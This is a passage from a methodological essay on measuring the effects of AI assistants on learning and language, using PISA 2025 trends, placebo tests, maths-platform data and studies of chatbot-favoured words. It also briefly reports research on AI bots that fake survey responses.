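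Renault and colleagues also simulated 100,000 scientists whose output never responded to AI. When they dated adoption by the first flag, 99.8% of tests showed a statistically significant gain, compared with 4.9% when they chose dates at random. Estimators designed for staggered adoption gave similar results, so they fix the three-group problem but not this one. The original chart had left out the month of adoption. When Renault and colleagues put it back, the chart showed a spike in output that month.

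Kusumegi and colleagues had already acknowledged that adopters might differ from others and might choose when to start. The comment adds that their chart would look much the same if AI did nothing, so the chart can't serve as evidence of a gain. AI may still change scientists' output, and the comment doesn't claim otherwise. Subtracting a placebo result from the original wouldn't isolate the true effect, because the size of the false gain depends on how often each rule flags a paper. Renault and colleagues have since published the criticism in the journal *PNAS*, with a further placebo test that gave the same pattern.

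A study of mental health could make the same mistake in the opposite direction. Suppose researchers date a patient's chatbot use from its first mention in a doctor's notes. Patients see doctors most when they are doing badly, so the first mention will tend to fall in a bad month. Their distress will then tend to ease, as it would have anyway, and the chatbot will appear to have helped. Researchers can avoid this by using a date unrelated to the outcome, such as the one in an account's registration record. The Chinese survey asked pupils to look up that date, and the usefulness of their answers depends on how many of them did.

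### Why start dates reveal only the personal effect

Even with accurate dates and a good comparison group, this method can't measure the shared effect, which cancels out just as it does when researchers compare users with non-users at one date. New users change by β plus γ times the rise in use around them, and non-users nearby change by γ times the same rise, so the difference is

(β + γΔX̄) − γΔX̄ = β,

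where ΔX̄ is the rise in the share of users.

Researchers can recover part of γ if use spreads faster in some groups than in others. Strömberg and colleagues tested whether never-users did worse as more of their classmates took up AI, perhaps because those classmates had more free time and distracted them. Going from a class with no users to a class full of them was associated with a 1.1% fall in never-users' marks (95% interval from a 3.3% fall to a 1.1% rise). A large shared effect *within* classrooms therefore looks unlikely.

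But that test fits a separate baseline for each month, which removes any effect that reached all the county's classes at once. If teachers everywhere set easier homework because they assumed AI would do it, or if parents stopped checking homework, never-users would lose as much in a class with few AI users as in a class with many, and neither the test nor the main estimate would show the loss.

The implied 9.9% fall in the county average therefore includes only the personal effect, βX̄. Suppose the county had given the same unaided test in 2022 and 2025, and the average had fallen by 14%. The remaining fall of about 4 points would combine the shared effect with everything else that changed for the county's pupils in those three years.

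## Comparing today with the years before assistants spread

If assistants change something for everyone at once, researchers have no unaffected region or late adopters to compare with. They can only compare with the years before assistants spread, so they need a measurement from that time, called a pre-diffusion baseline.

### Extending the old trend

In an interrupted time series, researchers fit a line to the results from before assistants spread, extend it to the present, and treat the gap between the line and the actual result as the effect of assistants. Extending the line is meant to account for any decline that had already begun. If researchers just subtracted the old average from today's, they would attribute that decline to assistants.

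Suppose a country gives the same unaided test every year, and the average falls by half a point a year, from 102.5 in 2017 to 100 in 2022. If that trend continued, the average would be 98.5 in 2025. If 80% of people use assistants by then and the actual average is 92.9, the gap is −5.6 points. Dividing by 0.8 gives −7, the full effect of universal use in the earlier invented examples, where β was −2 and γ was −5.

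In terms of the model,

gap = (β + γ)X̄ + u,

where u is everything else that moved the average away from its old path. The gap includes all of γ, even the part that crosses borders and so cancels out when researchers compare regions. But there is no comparison group to remove u. If phones cost pupils an extra 2 points over the same three years, the gap becomes −7.6, and the estimated effect of universal use becomes −9.5. Testing more pupils would not reduce this error.

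The method works best when the change is sudden and the data are frequent. If a law takes effect on a Monday and hospital admissions drop that week, few other causes could have started on the same day. Assistants spread over several years, so researchers should expect a gradual bend in the trend, which many other things could also produce. Word counts in scientific papers and monthly suicide figures at least provide many data points for finding a bend, but international school tests provide very few.

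### Four rounds of PISA

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds in reading, maths and science, usually every three years. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs it and published the 2025 results on 8 September 2026. More than 760,000 pupils from 91 countries and economies took part. The previous round was in 2022, before ChatGPT's release that November, so the 2025 round is the first since assistants spread. Pupils sit the test at school, so an assistant that does their homework can't directly raise their scores.

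Andreas Schleicher, who runs PISA, gives the 2025 averages and most of the changes since earlier rounds (Schleicher (2026), in *PISA 2025*). The OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026) adds the 15-point fall in maths between 2018 and 2022. Together these give the averages below for the 35 OECD countries with comparable results.

| | 2015 | 2018 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | 491 | 488 | 477 | 463 |
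| Maths | 487 | 489 | 474 | 465 |
| Science | 491 | about 490 | 487 | 484 |

The 2018 science figure is an estimate from the OECD's fitted ten-year trend and could be off by a couple of points. The 3-point fall in science since 2022 is not statistically significant. According to the OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025*, pupils of this age typically gain about 20 points in a year of schooling. The standard deviation within an average OECD country is about 100 points, so the latest fall in reading is about 0.14 standard deviations.

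The effect is so small that a 2-point error is serious, so it matters which countries go into an average. The 2025 maths average is 465 for these 35 countries but 463 for the whole OECD. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Summary of Estonia's PISA 2025 results* (2026) puts the OECD's fall in maths since 2022 at 11 points instead of 9. Subtracting the 2025 average for the whole OECD from the 2022 average for the 35 countries gives 11.

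### The baseline decides the answer

The next table applies the method to these averages. Each number is the actual 2025 score minus the projected one. A researcher would attribute this difference to assistants if nothing else had changed.

| Projection for 2025 | Reading | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change from 2022 | −14 | −9 | −3 |
| Line through 2018 and 2022 | −6 | +2 | −1 |
| Line fitted to 2015, 2018 and 2022 | −9 | −5 | −1 |
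| Line through 2015 and 2018 only | −18 | −29 | −4 |

In maths, the apparent effect ranges from a loss of almost a year and a half of schooling to a small gain, depending on the baseline. The large loss comes from leaving out the 2022 results, which attributes to assistants a drop that happened before ChatGPT existed. If we instead assume that scores would have kept falling as fast as they did between 2018 and 2022, a period that included the pandemic, we get the small gain. Neither approach is convincing, and a researcher who chose the baseline after seeing the results could support almost any claim about maths.

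Reading scores are below the projection in every row, which is better evidence that something went wrong after 2022. Starting the projection from an earlier year doesn't change this. Internazionale's *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (2026) reports a fall from a peak of 501 in 2012 to 466 in 2025, apparently for a smaller set of countries. If those countries also lost 14 points after 2022, their 2025 score is about 8 points below a straight line drawn through their 2012 and 2022 scores.

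These figures are less precise than they look. A line fitted to three results leaves only one spare observation for judging how far results normally stray from it. By the usual formula, the 95% interval around the −9 for reading extends about 55 points in each direction. Nobody seriously thinks reading scores might have risen or fallen by 50 points for no reason, but that belief comes from knowing about schools, because three rounds of PISA are too few to establish it.

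### Was it AI?

In *New PISA report reveals decline in student performance amid chronic teacher shortage* (2026), Education International, a federation of teachers' unions, says "excessive use of AI" contributed to the decline, along with shorter attention spans and a lack of teachers. The timing gives the claim about AI some support. Reading scores fell by about 1 point a year from 2015 to 2018, nearly 3 a year from 2018 to 2022, and nearly 5 a year after that.

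The change in which pupils lost ground is also suggestive. In reading, the gap between the richest and poorest quarters of pupils was 88 points in 2018 and 77 in 2025. Since 2022, the richest quarter has lost 20 points and the poorest 4, so the gap in 2022 must have been about 93. It grew before assistants spread, then shrank sharply. If better-off pupils were quicker to let assistants do their reading, one would expect a reversal like this. But they may instead have put less effort into a test that doesn't affect their grades.

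Other facts fit an AI explanation less well. Reading scores peaked in 2012 and science scores in 2009, so both were falling long before anyone had an assistant. The reading skills that got worse were also declining earlier. Between 2018 and 2022, pupils already had growing trouble evaluating a text or combining information from several places. An observer who first looked in 2025 might well have blamed AI summaries for these difficulties.

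Science scores barely changed after 2022, although a general loss of effort or ability should have lowered them too. Within countries, pupils' science scores correlate at 0.87 with their reading scores and 0.88 with maths. If assistants mostly replace reading and writing, that would explain why reading fell most, but not why maths fell while science barely changed.

Countries with similar access to assistants also had very different results. Reading scores did not change in the United Kingdom, as Sawchuk (2026) noted in *Reading Ability Craters on PISA International Exam*, but they fell by 16 points in Ireland and 17 in Canada. In Estonia, 58% of pupils use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn, compared with an OECD average of 46%, yet maths scores fell by only 2 points and science scores held steady. In Spain, 54% of pupils use them that often, and maths scores fell by 16 points.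 If assistants are doing harm, the amount must depend heavily on how pupils use them or how schools respond.

The pandemic makes 2022 a doubtful baseline. If 2022 was a temporary low, scores should have recovered by 2025, and the gap between actual and expected scores is larger than a comparison with 2022 suggests. If the pandemic did more damage to younger children, scores would have kept falling even without assistants. The pupils in the 2025 round were 10 or 11 when the pandemic began, an age at which children move from basic literacy to harder texts. The length of school closures doesn't show which possibility is right. Sweden kept its schools open in the spring of 2020, and its reading score fell 21 points between 2022 and 2025, while Costa Rica closed its schools for about 20 weeks and its reading score did not change.

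Much else changed for pupils between 2022 and 2025. The share who spend more than an hour a day browsing social networks rose by almost six percentage points. Fewer parents asked their children what they had done at school. The share of pupils at schools that ban phones rose from 34% to 49%, and these bans may have raised scores and hidden some of the harm from other causes. All of these changes are part of u. The OECD concludes that no single cause explains the decline, and its main explanation for the fall in reading covers attention, discipline, absence, reading habits and the pandemic.

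PISA can still rule out some very large effects. The study of a Chinese county described earlier estimated that pupils who used AI lost 0.84 SD in maths. If the 46% of OECD pupils who use chatbots at least weekly for learning had lost that much, the OECD average would have fallen by about 39 points, but it fell by 9. It is hard to believe that something else raised maths scores by 30 points in the same three years. More likely, the loss is much smaller in most OECD schools, or it shows up in monthly exams on recent lessons and much less in a test of skills that pupils build up over years.

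### Pupils who use AI for schoolwork

PISA also asked pupils how they use chatbots. Across the OECD, 31% of pupils frequently use them to do preliminary research on a new topic, 30% to summarise assigned reading and 29% to draft text for writing assignments. According to the country note for Spain in the OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* (2026), only 14% of pupils across the OECD never or almost never use them for any of the schoolwork tasks in the questionnaire.

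Pupils who used AI for research, summaries or drafting scored about 20 points lower in science than those who didn't. But pupils who used a chatbot once or twice a week "to help them learn" scored about the same as those who never did. The pattern also varied by country. In New Zealand, pupils who regularly drafted text with AI scored 36 points lower than other pupils, while in Thailand they scored 24 points higher.

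The OECD introduced a video about these findings by asking why students who use less AI often do better. Comparing students by how much they use AI, as this question does, can't detect harm that reached all of them. Struggling students may also be more likely to turn to AI, as Schleicher points out.

The science trend gives a rough check on the 20-point gap. If drafting with AI lowered each frequent user's score by 20 points, and 29% of pupils are frequent users, the average should have fallen by about 6 points. If the loss applied to all 86% of pupils who use AI for at least one of the tasks, the average should have fallen by about 17 points. It fell by only 3 points, which could be due to chance. This suggests that much of the gap comes from which pupils use AI often, rather than from AI's effect on them, unless something else was raising science scores. The comparison isn't conclusive,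 because the science test had changed.

### Age, year and birth year

PISA tests only 15-year-olds, so each round tests pupils born later than those in the previous round. The pupils in the 2025 round were mostly born in 2009. If they read worse than the 2022 pupils, the reason might be something about life in 2025, such as assistants, or something about growing up when they did, such as having a tablet at age four. Researchers call the first a period effect and the second a cohort effect.

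The table shows the birth years of people who reach a given age in a given year.

| Age reached | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 2006 | 2009 | 2012 |
| 16 | 2003 | 2006 | 2009 |
| 19 | 2000 | 2003 | 2006 |

PISA compares results along the middle row, where age stays fixed but the calendar year and birth year change together. Following people born in 2009 from age 13 to 16 keeps the birth year fixed, but they get older as the calendar year changes. Comparing people of different ages in 2025 keeps the calendar year fixed, but their birth years also differ. No comparison in the table changes only one of age, calendar year and birth year.

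A larger survey would have the same problem, because birth year is just calendar year minus age. Suppose each has a steady effect:

score = a × age + p × year + c × birth year + a constant.

We can add any number k to a and to c, subtract it from p, and get the same predictions, since k × age − k × year + k × birth year = 0. Reading scores fell by 14 points in three years, or about 4.7 a year. The model fits the data equally well with p at −4.7 and c at 0, with p at 0 and c at −4.7, or with any other pair that adds up to −4.7.

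Researchers therefore have to add an assumption, such as that reading ability barely changes between the ages of 35 and 38. Under that assumption, if people born in 1988 read worse in 2026 than in 2023, neither age nor birth year can explain the decline, so something that happened in those years must have caused it. The OECD's adult skills survey, whose second round dates from 2023, could supply the earlier measurement, although assistants were already spreading by then. A sudden drop at the same date in every age group would also suggest a period effect, because differences between birth cohorts are usually gradual.

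Another option is to look at how well the same children read when they were younger. Schleicher compares PISA with PIRLS, an international reading test for children aged about 9 or 10, and finds that most of the falls in PISA reading followed earlier falls in PIRLS. This suggests that much of the problem began in early childhood, before the children had assistants. The age groups match well for PISA 2022, because many of the children who were the right age for PIRLS in 2016 were the right age for PISA six years later. They match less well for PISA 2025, because children who took PIRLS at 9 or 10 in 2021 were only 13 or 14 by then, too young for PISA.

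### When pupils stop trying

A baseline is useful only if a score means the same thing at both dates. A test score depends on effort as well as ability, and pupils in most countries said they had tried less hard on PISA in 2025 than in 2022 or 2018. They also rushed more. When judging simple statements that test reading fluency, the share of pupils who answered quickly and wrongly rose from almost 7% in 2018 to 11% in 2025. In the rest of the reading test, quick wrong answers became more common and more pupils reached every question.

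Falling effort probably isn't the whole explanation. The OECD's *Trends in reading scores over three PISA cycles* looked for signs that pupils were getting tired or not paying attention. In most countries, reading scores fell, if anything, more among pupils who took the reading test first, when they were fresh. The OECD also checked responses to a set of statements, some of which a careful pupil should agree with and some not. The share of pupils who gave the same answer to all of them was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2018 or 2022.

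It is also unclear whether lower effort should count as a measurement error. If pupils could read as well as ever but didn't care about PISA, the test would exaggerate the harm. But if assistants have made them less willing to struggle with a long text, as the experiments by Liu and colleagues hint, lower effort is part of the harm. Paying a random half of pupils for correct answers would help to separate ability from willingness. If the fall in scores since 2022 disappeared among the paid pupils, they would still have the ability but be less willing to use it without a reward.

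### When the test or the sample changes

The science test changed in 2025, while the reading and maths frameworks stayed as they were in 2022. The UK government's *PISA 2025 national report for England* explains that the new science framework adds the ability to judge whether scientific information is credible. The OECD puts old and new results on a common scale, but pupils who are weak at recalling science and good at spotting a dubious source would still do relatively better on the new test. Steady science scores are one of the main arguments against blaming AI, but science is also the subject whose test content changed most.

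The mix of pupils tested can change as well. In Catalonia, the share of eligible pupils whom schools excluded from the test rose from 5.6% in 2022 to 23.2% in 2025. The OECD does not report Catalonia's results separately, and says that exclusions this high most likely push scores up. If, for example, the newly excluded pupils would have scored 60 points below the rest, leaving them out would raise Catalonia's average by about 11 points, more than the OECD average fell in maths. Chalkbeat (2026) reports that sampling problems in the United States could have made the country's results too high or too low.

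Some countries have the opposite problem. Cambodia and El Salvador now keep more poor and rural children in school until 15, so PISA includes pupils it would have missed ten years ago. This can lower a country's average even if no child is learning less. The OECD therefore also tracks the score that the best 25% of all 15-year-olds reach, counting those who are out of school, because widening access has little effect on who is in that group.

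### When an assistant does the measuring

Homework marks became a less reliable measure of what pupils could do once assistants spread. In the Chinese county, homework marks rose among AI users while exam marks fell, so an education bureau that tracked only homework would have seen an improvement. The same change affects any data series based on unsupervised writing, including coursework grades, university application essays and take-home tests for job applicants. Researchers can still use writing from before 2022 as a record of what people wrote unaided, but they need to compare it with supervised writing from later years.

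Much of what we know about mood and beliefs comes from online surveys, which are vulnerable too. In *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, Sean Westwood (2025) built an AI program that fills in surveys while pretending to be a particular person. It remembers its earlier answers and matches its writing to that person's level of education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of the standard questions that researchers use to catch inattentive or fake respondents. This shows that AI can fake survey responses convincingly, but not how often this happens.

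Real participants also use assistants to write their answers. In a survey reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants on a popular research platform said they had used AI to help them answer open-ended questions. The researchers also compared AI-written answers with human answers from three studies that predate ChatGPT, and found that the AI's answers were more alike and more positive. A researcher who compared open-ended answers from 2021 and 2026 might therefore conclude that people had become more cheerful and more uniform in their opinions, even if the only change was that some participants now used AI to write their answers.

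Multiple-choice results can shift in the same way. Suppose 25% of adults have at least moderate depressive symptoms in both 2022 and 2026, but by 2026 AI produces a tenth of the responses to an online survey, and only 5% of those report such symptoms. The 2026 survey will then show 23%, and a real rise of 2 points would be hidden. If the AI tends to choose gloomier answers than people, the survey will show a rise that didn't happen. Removing suspicious responses helps only if the checks can recognise them, and Westwood's results suggest that the usual checks can't.

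### What a usable baseline needs

A baseline should have many measurements from before assistants spread. With three rounds of PISA, the projection for reading had a margin of 55 points either way. Ten yearly results with the same scatter around a straight line would cut the margin to about 8 points for a projection three years ahead. That would still be too wide to detect a loss of 5 points, and it assumes the old trend would have continued in a straight line.

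The test should also stay the same, with supervision and the same rules about who takes part. If it has to change, researchers can give the old and new versions to random halves of one year's pupils to see how much of the difference in scores comes from the test. Testing several age groups helps with the problem of birth years. In each round, researchers should also measure how many people use assistants and for what, because they need X̄ to convert a gap into an effect of use. They should choose their projection before they see the new results, so that they can't pick whichever row of the table suits them.

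Researchers can still build some baselines from old material. A school that kept handwritten exam essays from 2019 could mix them with essays that this year's pupils write under the same conditions, type them all up and give them to examiners who don't know the dates. That would remove any drift in marking standards, but it would not separate the effect of assistants from that of social networks or missed school, which changed over the same years. To do that, researchers need a second outcome that those other influences affect and assistants don't.

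## Using outcomes that assistants cannot affect as the comparison

Phones, missed lessons and weaker attention can affect how well pupils solve problems of every kind, while chatbots should mainly affect how well pupils solve the kinds that chatbots can solve. Researchers can therefore compare the change in an outcome that assistants can affect with the change in a similar outcome that they can't, called a control outcome. This is difference-in-differences again, but it compares two outcomes in one population instead of one outcome in two populations, so it still works when everyone is exposed.

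In the invented country, test scores were falling by half a point a year before assistants spread, and phones lowered pupils' scores by another 2 points between 2022 and 2025. By 2025, 80% of people used assistants. As before, universal use would lower scores by 7 points (β = −2, γ = −5), but now only on written problems; assistants have no effect on graph problems.

| | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
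| Written problems | 100 | 90.9 | −9.1 |
| Graph problems | 96 | 92.5 | −3.5 |
| Written minus graph | 4 | −1.6 | −5.6 |

Extending the old trend in written problems would again give a loss of 7.6 points, which includes the effect of phones. Subtracting the change in graph problems removes both the effect of phones and the old decline, leaving −5.6. Dividing by 0.8 gives −7, the effect of universal use.

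In terms of the model,

change in written problems − change in graph problems = (β + γ)X̄ + (u₁ − u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are everything else that changed the scores on written and graph problems. The method assumes parallel trends between the two outcomes, so u₁ and u₂ must be equal. If phones cost pupils 3 points on written problems and only 2 on graph problems, the estimate becomes −6.6, and dividing by 0.8 gives −8.25 instead of −7.

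### Maths problems that students can paste into a chatbot

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to ALEKS, an online maths program that more than four million students use each year. The researchers compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot in seconds, with graph problems, which require students to read a plot and move parts of it on the screen. One researcher sorted 100 problems by hand. A language model's labels matched 86% of those decisions, and the model then sorted the rest.

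The data on study time cover 3.2 million attempts at learning a topic between 2015 and 2025. The researchers also had 12.2 million response times from a placement test that decides which maths course new college students can take. Some students sit this test under supervision and others at home. The table shows the estimated change in word problems relative to graph problems over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release.

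| Outcome | Students | Relative change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study time | College | −26.9% | −34% to −19% |
| Study time | High school | −31.3% | −37% to −25% |
| Study time | Middle school | −9.0% | −15% to −3% |
| Study time | Grade 5 | −1.3% | −9% to +7% |
| Response time, unsupervised test | Entering college | −11.6% | −16% to −7% |
| Response time, supervised test | Entering college | 0% | −3% to +3% |

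If students had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have been quicker under supervision too, but they weren't. The pattern by age also fits AI use, since older students do more of their work alone. Study time on graph problems stayed stable throughout.

Study time does not measure learning, though. Suppose an honest attempt at a word problem takes eight minutes and pasting it into a chatbot takes one. If students paste 15% of the problems, average time, calculated on the researchers' logarithmic scale, falls by 27%. It would fall by the same amount if no one pasted anything and a chatbot's explanations helped every student finish each problem in just under six minutes. Students in the first case would have skipped some of their practice, while those in the second might have learned as much as before.

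The supervised test provides more direct evidence about learning because it includes some randomly assigned questions on material that students should have retained. On these questions, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. This would lower a student's chance of a correct answer from 60% to 53%. By the usual conversion, the loss is about 0.16 standard deviations, close to the 0.2 in the Turkish classroom trial. On the unsupervised test, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students had a chatbot to help them.

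### How much the maths results can support

The evidence for lost knowledge is much weaker than the evidence for saved time. It comes from 6,698 answers to 66 questions, and the interval for the fall in the odds of a correct answer runs from 2% to 44%. The data begin in mid-2020, so all the data from before ChatGPT come from the pandemic and its aftermath. The test and the study-time data also cover different students, so nobody can check whether the students who hurried through word problems were the ones who later got them wrong.

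Weaker reading is another possible explanation. Word problems require more reading than graph problems, and PISA reading scores fell more than maths scores after 2022. Weaker reading could explain most of the result if students entering college had lost as much in reading as the PISA pupils, about 0.14 standard deviations, and if nearly all of that loss carried over to word problems and none to graph problems. That is an extreme assumption, and weak readers would probably also have slowed down on the supervised test, which didn't happen. Reading could plausibly explain a smaller part of the result.

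Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use would predict both a fall in scores on supervised tests and a rise on unsupervised ones. But the two changes could have different causes. Even if weaker reading caused all of the fall, the rise would still be good evidence that students use chatbots during unsupervised tests.

The study-time results fail the check on earlier trends. Before ChatGPT, college students were already becoming slower at word problems relative to graph problems, by about 0.7% a quarter. Rismanchian and colleagues note that this drift ran opposite to the later change, so allowing for it increases the estimated fall among college students from 27% to 36%. They also acknowledge that the drift looks partly cyclical. If so, it might have reversed without ChatGPT, in which case the original 27% estimate would be too large.

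The estimated fall in college students' study time also depends on the shape that the researchers assume for the change. It is 10% if they assume a sudden drop, 27% for a steady decline, and 42% for a curve. One resampling test found no evidence of any fall (p = 1.00). Rismanchian and colleagues think the test failed because differences between quarters account for almost all the variation in exposure, but that is hard to accept because every quarter contains both kinds of problem. But when they randomly relabelled the problems 1,000 times, the chance of a gap as large as the real one was below 0.1%. The evidence that study time fell is therefore fairly strong, but the size of the fall is uncertain.

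Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, the publisher that owns ALEKS. That gives them unusually good data, but it also makes it important for outsiders to repeat the analysis.

### Words that chatbots favour

Language researchers use the same design with words as the outcomes. Early versions of ChatGPT used some words, such as "delve", far more often than people did. If people start using those words more while their use of other words stays the same, assistants are a likely cause.

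Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, were among the first to look for this in speech, and they have since extended their data to April 2026. They asked GPT models to polish thousands of human-written texts and recorded which words became more common. With GPT-3.5, the odds that an edited scientific abstract contained "delve" were about 380 times the odds for the original. They then transcribed 737,083 hours of podcast episodes that software had classified as unscripted conversation.

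The comparison for each favoured word was a synthetic control, a weighted combination of words that the models neither overused nor avoided. The weights were chosen so that the combined use of these words closely followed that of the favoured word during the six years before ChatGPT. Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than its synthetic control (95% interval 22% to 63%). The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts and 9% in a general sample, while sports podcasts had a 7% fall. Of the 36 words the models favoured most, 28 became more common.

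This design allows far more placebo tests than Italy's ban on ChatGPT did. Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis for 100 control words, and none departed from its expected path as much as "delve" did, which gives a p-value of 1/101, or about 0.01. They also reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had been released on each of 28 earlier dates, and found no comparable change in the favoured words.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, made a simpler comparison. They used 22 million words from 17 science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from each podcast before and after 2022. The use of 20 favoured words rose by a weighted average of 23%, while the use of 87 synonyms rose by 3%. A gap that large is unlikely to be chance if the words vary independently. The individual words are much less consistent. "Delve" rose by 47%, but only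 from about 30 uses to about 50, and "realm" and "crucial", which are often associated with chatbots, became clearly less common.

Some of the 23% may not come from assistants. One of the words that clearly rose was "align", which people use when discussing how to make AI follow human values. The mix of speech also changed, with *Lex Fridman*, a long interview show, going from about 21% of the words before 2022 to 31% afterwards, even though the number of episodes from each podcast stayed the same. Anderson and colleagues don't claim that chatbots caused the change.

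### What writing adds, and why speech is better evidence

Researchers can compare far more text and many more languages in writing. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences in each language, asked it to finish them, and compared its endings with the journalists'. In English, the model used "emphasize" in 5,180 endings and the journalists used it in 16. Juzek then tracked the 20 words the model overused most in each language from 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, along with 20 words that the model and the journalists used about equally.

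The favoured words became 15.1% more common on average, while the comparison words became 4.5% less common. The favoured words rose relative to the comparison words in 28 of the 34 languages. If each language were an independent coin toss, a result at least that lopsided would happen about once in 10,000 tries. But the languages aren't fully independent, since they share world events and often the same news agencies.

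The results also vary widely between languages. Use of the favoured words rose by 71% in German and 26% in English, but fell in eight languages, including by 33% in Persian and 30% in Japanese. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek could not correct for this without information about the source of each sentence. A site that closed or joined the collection could therefore change the frequency of a word even if no journalist wrote differently.

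A larger problem is that when a word chatbots favour appears in a news article, a chatbot may have written it. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites estimates that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model, and that language models had modified about 22% of the content of computer science papers. If a scientist asks an assistant to polish an abstract, "delve" can appear in print even if the scientist has not started using the word.

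Written opinions are open to the same doubt. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) found that extensive use of a model led to nearly 70% more essays that took no side on the question. It also found that models changed the meaning of essays even when asked only to correct the grammar. A reader of a neutral essay can't tell whether its author has no firm view or the model edited one out.

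People choose their own words in unscripted conversation, so a word that assistants favour is better evidence there than in writing that the person has changed. Speech can also reveal effects on people who don't use assistants, because they can pick up a word from a colleague or a podcast. The comparison between words includes this part of the shared effect but can't show how large that part is.

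An experiment by Yakura and colleagues shows that direct contact with a chatbot is enough to change someone's speech. They had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one word from each of several pairs, such as "mug" rather than "cup". After a three-minute distraction, the participants described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other word 23%. Only 15 people noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary. The change in podcasts could have happened in the same way, but the experiment measured speech only minutes after contact, while podcast speech changed over years.

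### More varied words, less varied ideas

Many people worry more about everyone starting to write and think alike than about particular words. Assistants tend to make the texts they edit more uniform. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) found that when models rewrote texts, the variance in the complexity of the writing fell by 21% to 50%. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) reviewed 19 studies in *Does generative AI make us think alike?* and found that what people create with AI is slightly less varied.

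A loss of this kind could easily go unnoticed in a whole literature. If models rewrite 22% of papers and leave the average complexity unchanged, a 21% to 50% fall in variance among those papers lowers the overall variance by only about 5% to 11%. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes of many kinds in 2.5 million full-text papers from 2015 to 2025. It found no clear break in vocabulary diversity in 2022. The topics of health and life science papers seemed to become more alike, but mostly because journals added standard passages about licences and author contributions.

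The same analysis found that, of 14,484 words, 796 surged in use after 2022, 199 declined, and 71 rose and then fell. Bekkerman and colleagues used an interrupted time series to select words whose own trends changed in 2022, so the surges can't also serve as independent evidence that AI caused them. They did not compare these words with control words. Testing this many words would also produce hundreds of false breaks unless the significance threshold was stricter than 5%. But false breaks should be about evenly divided between rises and falls, and there were four times as many surges as declines.

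The evidence from college application essays is more worrying. In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements by 372,793 applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release. The later essays used more varied words, but their ideas were less varied, both within each essay and between applicants. Readers still judged the later essays more creative, apparently because of the vocabulary. Someone who measured only the variety of words would have concluded that the essays had become more diverse.

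The study compares essays over time and has no control outcome, because an assistant can change both the words and the ideas in an essay. *Impersonal Statements*, an earlier version of the study, reports that checks ruled out existing trends and effects of the pandemic. But the US Supreme Court restricted race-conscious admissions in June 2023, just before the first full application season after ChatGPT's release, and many colleges changed their essay questions in response. The shifts were largest among minority applicants, who had particular reason to write differently after the ruling. Moon and colleagues also ran three controlled experiments in which AI use produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. These experiments make AI a believable cause, but they don't show how much of the change among real applicants it explains.

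### Favoured words were already becoming more common

Chatbots learned their vocabulary from people, so they may favour words that were already becoming more common. In that case, use of the favoured words would have grown relative to the comparison words even without ChatGPT. Juzek had data back to 2012 for ten languages, and some of the favoured words were already rising slowly before 2022, though they rose faster afterwards.

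How much this matters depends on the size of the earlier trend. In the news data, use of the favoured words grew about 20% relative to the comparison words over three years. If it had already been growing 6.4% a year, the old trend would explain the whole increase. If it had been growing 2% a year, the old trend would explain about 6 of the 20 percentage points. Yakura and colleagues handled this better than the other two studies did, because they chose comparison words that had followed the same trend as each favoured word for years.

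Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, show how misleading a short baseline can be. They analysed all 14,262 papers published since 1982 at CHI, the largest conference on how people use computers. Papers became harder to read, but the shift towards longer words began before any of their writers could have used a chatbot. Phrases shared between papers became more common from 2021 and returned to their usual level in 2026. Vocabulary became more varied, as it did in the application essays. Kosch and colleagues conclude that chatbots accelerated an older trend towards denser prose, although they can't tell from their data how far that trend would have gone without chatbots.

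Words that chatbots favour can also go out of fashion. By the last six months of the podcast data, use of "delve" was 15% below its synthetic control in science and technology podcasts and 35% below it in the general sample. People had learned to recognise it as a chatbot word, and newer models had largely stopped overusing it. A researcher who collected data only in 2026 would have missed the rise and might have concluded that chatbots make people say "delve" less. That would be true in a sense, because people who avoid a word so they don't sound like a chatbot are also responding to chatbots.

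### When assistants affect the control outcome too

Assistants may later affect a control outcome that they cannot affect today. Rismanchian and colleagues warn that models can increasingly interpret images and operate a web browser, which would let them solve graph problems as well. Suppose that this happens in the invented country. Assistants still lower performance on written problems by 5.6 points, but they now also lower performance on graph problems by half as much, 2.8 points, so the estimate shrinks from −5.6 to −2.8. A researcher who repeated the study every year might report that the harm was fading, when it had actually spread to graph problems. Trying current models on the control problems before each round would give some warning.

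Comparison words have a similar problem. If people who talk to chatbots start to speak more formally in general, the comparison words may rise too, and the estimate will be too small. If people say "delve" instead of "explore", "explore" falls as "delve" rises, and the estimate will be too large because it counts the same switch twice. Yakura and colleagues therefore excluded the 20 words closest in meaning to each favoured word, whereas Anderson and colleagues deliberately used synonyms. The double counting makes little difference when a favoured word is much rarer than its synonyms, as "delve" is.

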